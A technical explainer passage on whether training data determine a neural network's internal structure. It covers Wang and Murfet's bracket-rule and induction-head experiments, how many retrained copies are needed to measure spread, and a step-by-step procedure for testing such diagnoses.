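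Knowing a network's wiring helps most in predicting its neurons' responses when there are few connections, because fewer connection strengths remain unknown. Lappalainen and colleagues checked this with artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. They gave each new network the wiring of an existing one, but not its connection strengths, and trained it on the same task. The median correlation between corresponding neurons' responses was 0.85 when 10 per cent of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80 per cent did. When the new networks were also given noisy estimates of the strengths, the median correlation exceeded 0.9 at every connection density.

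*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) examines how many neurons researchers must record to predict the activity of the rest. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar trained an artificial "student" network to match the activity of some of the neurons in a "teacher" network, which had the same wiring but different neuron properties. Matching a small number of neurons was enough to predict the others well above chance. The minimum number depended on how many independent patterns made up the network's activity, not on the total number of neurons. The method failed when the student's wiring differed from the teacher's. Their theory also estimates which neurons to record first.

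Researchers can measure any neuron in an artificial network, so they could use the same method to find copies that resemble the original. But this would not show that the training data determine the parts they measured. Measuring w₁ in one copy of the two-weight model lets researchers work out w₂ in that copy, though other copies can still have different values of both.

### Changing what a network learns

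With language models, researchers can change the training data and retrain. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried to predict which changes would alter a chosen internal structure. They first used small transformers that learn to recognize correctly nested strings of brackets. The training data deliberately omit every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((", so a model can classify the training data correctly either by checking the nesting or by only comparing the counts.

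Two rules then fit the training data perfectly. The nested rule requires the brackets to match up properly, while the equal-count rule only requires as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nested rule classifies all the omitted strings correctly and the equal-count rule gets them all wrong, so testing a network on these strings shows which rule it has learned.

Wang and Murfet wanted to influence this choice without showing the networks any of the omitted strings. According to singular learning theory, when two solutions fit n examples equally well, the Bayesian posterior favours the one with the lower local learning coefficient. The odds in its favour are roughly n^Δλ, where Δλ is the difference between the coefficients. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, the odds are about 100 to 1. Wang and Murfet assume that ordinary training similarly favours solutions with lower coefficients.

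They used susceptibilities to find training examples that would change one solution's coefficient more than the other's, which led them to two kinds of string. An "almost nested" string is correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. An "almost equal" string has two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and at most positions the string so far contains more closing than opening brackets. Both rules reject both kinds of string, so adding these strings to the training data leaves the two rules equally consistent with it.

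For each dataset, Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks, using every combination of ten seeds and ten data orders:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

The extra "almost nested" strings raised the learning coefficient of the nested solution, as predicted, and all 100 networks learned the equal-count rule. The "almost equal" strings also shifted the results in the intended direction, but the theory had predicted that they would do so by raising the coefficient of the equal-count solution. Instead, they lowered both coefficients, and the nested solution's fell more. The theory therefore helped to find influential examples but only partly predicted their effects.

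The experiment also shows that a fall in spread does not by itself confirm a diagnosis. With the "almost nested" strings, the networks nearly all agreed about the omitted strings, although the data still fit both rules. The new examples had changed which rule the networks tended to learn, much as weight decay selects one solution in the two-weight model. To settle the question, new data must contradict at least one of the rules. The string "))((" with the label "incorrect" would do this, because the equal-count rule would label it "correct".

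In a second experiment, Wang and Murfet targeted the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. They used the same kind of two-layer language model as Baker and colleagues and changed how much certain tokens counted in the training loss, mostly tokens that continued a sequence from earlier in the text. They trained four networks at each setting. When these tokens did not count at all, induction heads almost completely failed to form. When they counted four times as much as usual, the heads formed earlier, and networks often had three of them instead of the usual one or two.

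The circuit therefore depends on these tokens, but removing them also somewhat altered how the network's other components responded to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets. A test that removes an equal number of random tokens would help separate the effect of losing these particular tokens from the effect of having less data.

### How many copies are needed?

Suppose the values from M independent copies are normally distributed with true standard deviation σ and measured standard deviation s. Then (M − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives the intervals in the second column below. The last column uses the F distribution to compare the spread before and after adding data, with M new copies each time.

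| Copies | 95% interval for σ, as a multiple of s | Fall in s needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 68% |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 50% |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 | 37% |
| 50 | 0.84 to 1.25 | 25% |

Five copies may be enough to show that a large spread has almost vanished, but not that it has fallen by half. Even with 50 copies, a test will miss a true fall of 25 per cent about half the time, because the measured fall is as likely to be below the detection threshold as above it. Estimating a standard deviation to within about 10 per cent takes around 200 copies.

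Testing the same copies on more inputs does not replace training more copies, because the average spread across five copies depends on which five seeds were drawn, even with 10,000 inputs. Copies that share random choices provide less information than independent ones. The 100 bracket networks used only ten seeds and ten data orders, so the comparison between 0.310 and 0.497 is less certain than it would be with 100 independent runs.

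These intervals don't apply when copies fall into distinct groups, as they did with the bracket rules and the T4c cells. It is then better to report how many copies are in each group. A set of five copies has about a 16 per cent chance of missing a rule that 31 per cent of training runs learn.

### A procedure for testing a diagnosis

1. Name the quantity, the inputs and the kind of copies. "This head is poorly constrained" is too vague to test. "Across retrained copies, the matching head's average attention to the previous token varies widely on these 1,000 sentences" is specific enough.
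2. Choose perturbed or retrained copies to suit the claim, and vary the pretraining run if the claim covers the pretraining data. Use a small trial to estimate the spread, then decide how many copies to train.
3. Check that the copies fit equally well. Set a tolerance for the training loss in advance, discard copies that exceed it and report how many there were. Check held-out accuracy as well.
4. If the claim concerns a component, match it across copies with one fixed rule, and apply the same rule to untrained networks as a baseline.
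5. Repeat the analysis of each copy with fresh prompts, and subtract the noise of the analysis from the variance between copies.
6. Test with new data. Write down which examples should settle the open part, how far the spread should fall, and where it should not fall. Retrain one set of copies with those examples and another with the same number of ordinary examples. Finally, compare the predictions with outcomes that neither set has seen.

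The second set in step 6 helps to distinguish several possible results:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The spread falls only where predicted, and only with the new examples | The diagnosis is right, provided the new examples rule out some of the alternatives |
| It falls just as much with ordinary examples | The original dataset was too small or training was unfinished |
| The new examples reduce it everywhere | They constrain more than expected, or they changed which solutions training prefers |
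| It doesn't fall | The examples miss the open part, or the networks have not learned them |

### When retraining is too expensive

Most researchers can't retrain a large language model even once, but they can retrain smaller versions and check whether the spread across seeds changes steadily with size. They can also use public models already trained from several seeds, such as the nine copies of Pythia-70M that McCann compared. Extrapolating to a much larger model is still a guess, but a better-informed one if the result holds at several sizes.

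Another option is to start several runs from one saved checkpoint and train each on the new data, mixed with some of the old data so that the network doesn't forget it. This can show what the remaining training leaves undetermined, but not what different choices before the checkpoint would have changed.

Like Lappalainen and colleagues, researchers can also filter existing copies. They would make many perturbed copies of one network, keep those that fit both the original data and the new observations, and see where the spread has fallen. A precise observation leaves few copies. If 1,000 copies' predictions have a standard deviation of 1.41 around the observed value, only about 56 will be within 0.1 of it. Weighting each copy by how well it fits the observation makes better use of the copies than a strict cutoff.

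The squared-cosine formula takes even less computation, because it needs only one network's gradients with the steep directions removed. It can suggest which new examples are worth collecting before anyone trains on them. Like other local methods, the formula and filtering can miss distant solutions. Researchers can also collect a few outcomes from the doubtful region and compare them with the original network's predictions. This shows whether the network is wrong there, but not whether a different answer would also have fit the training data.
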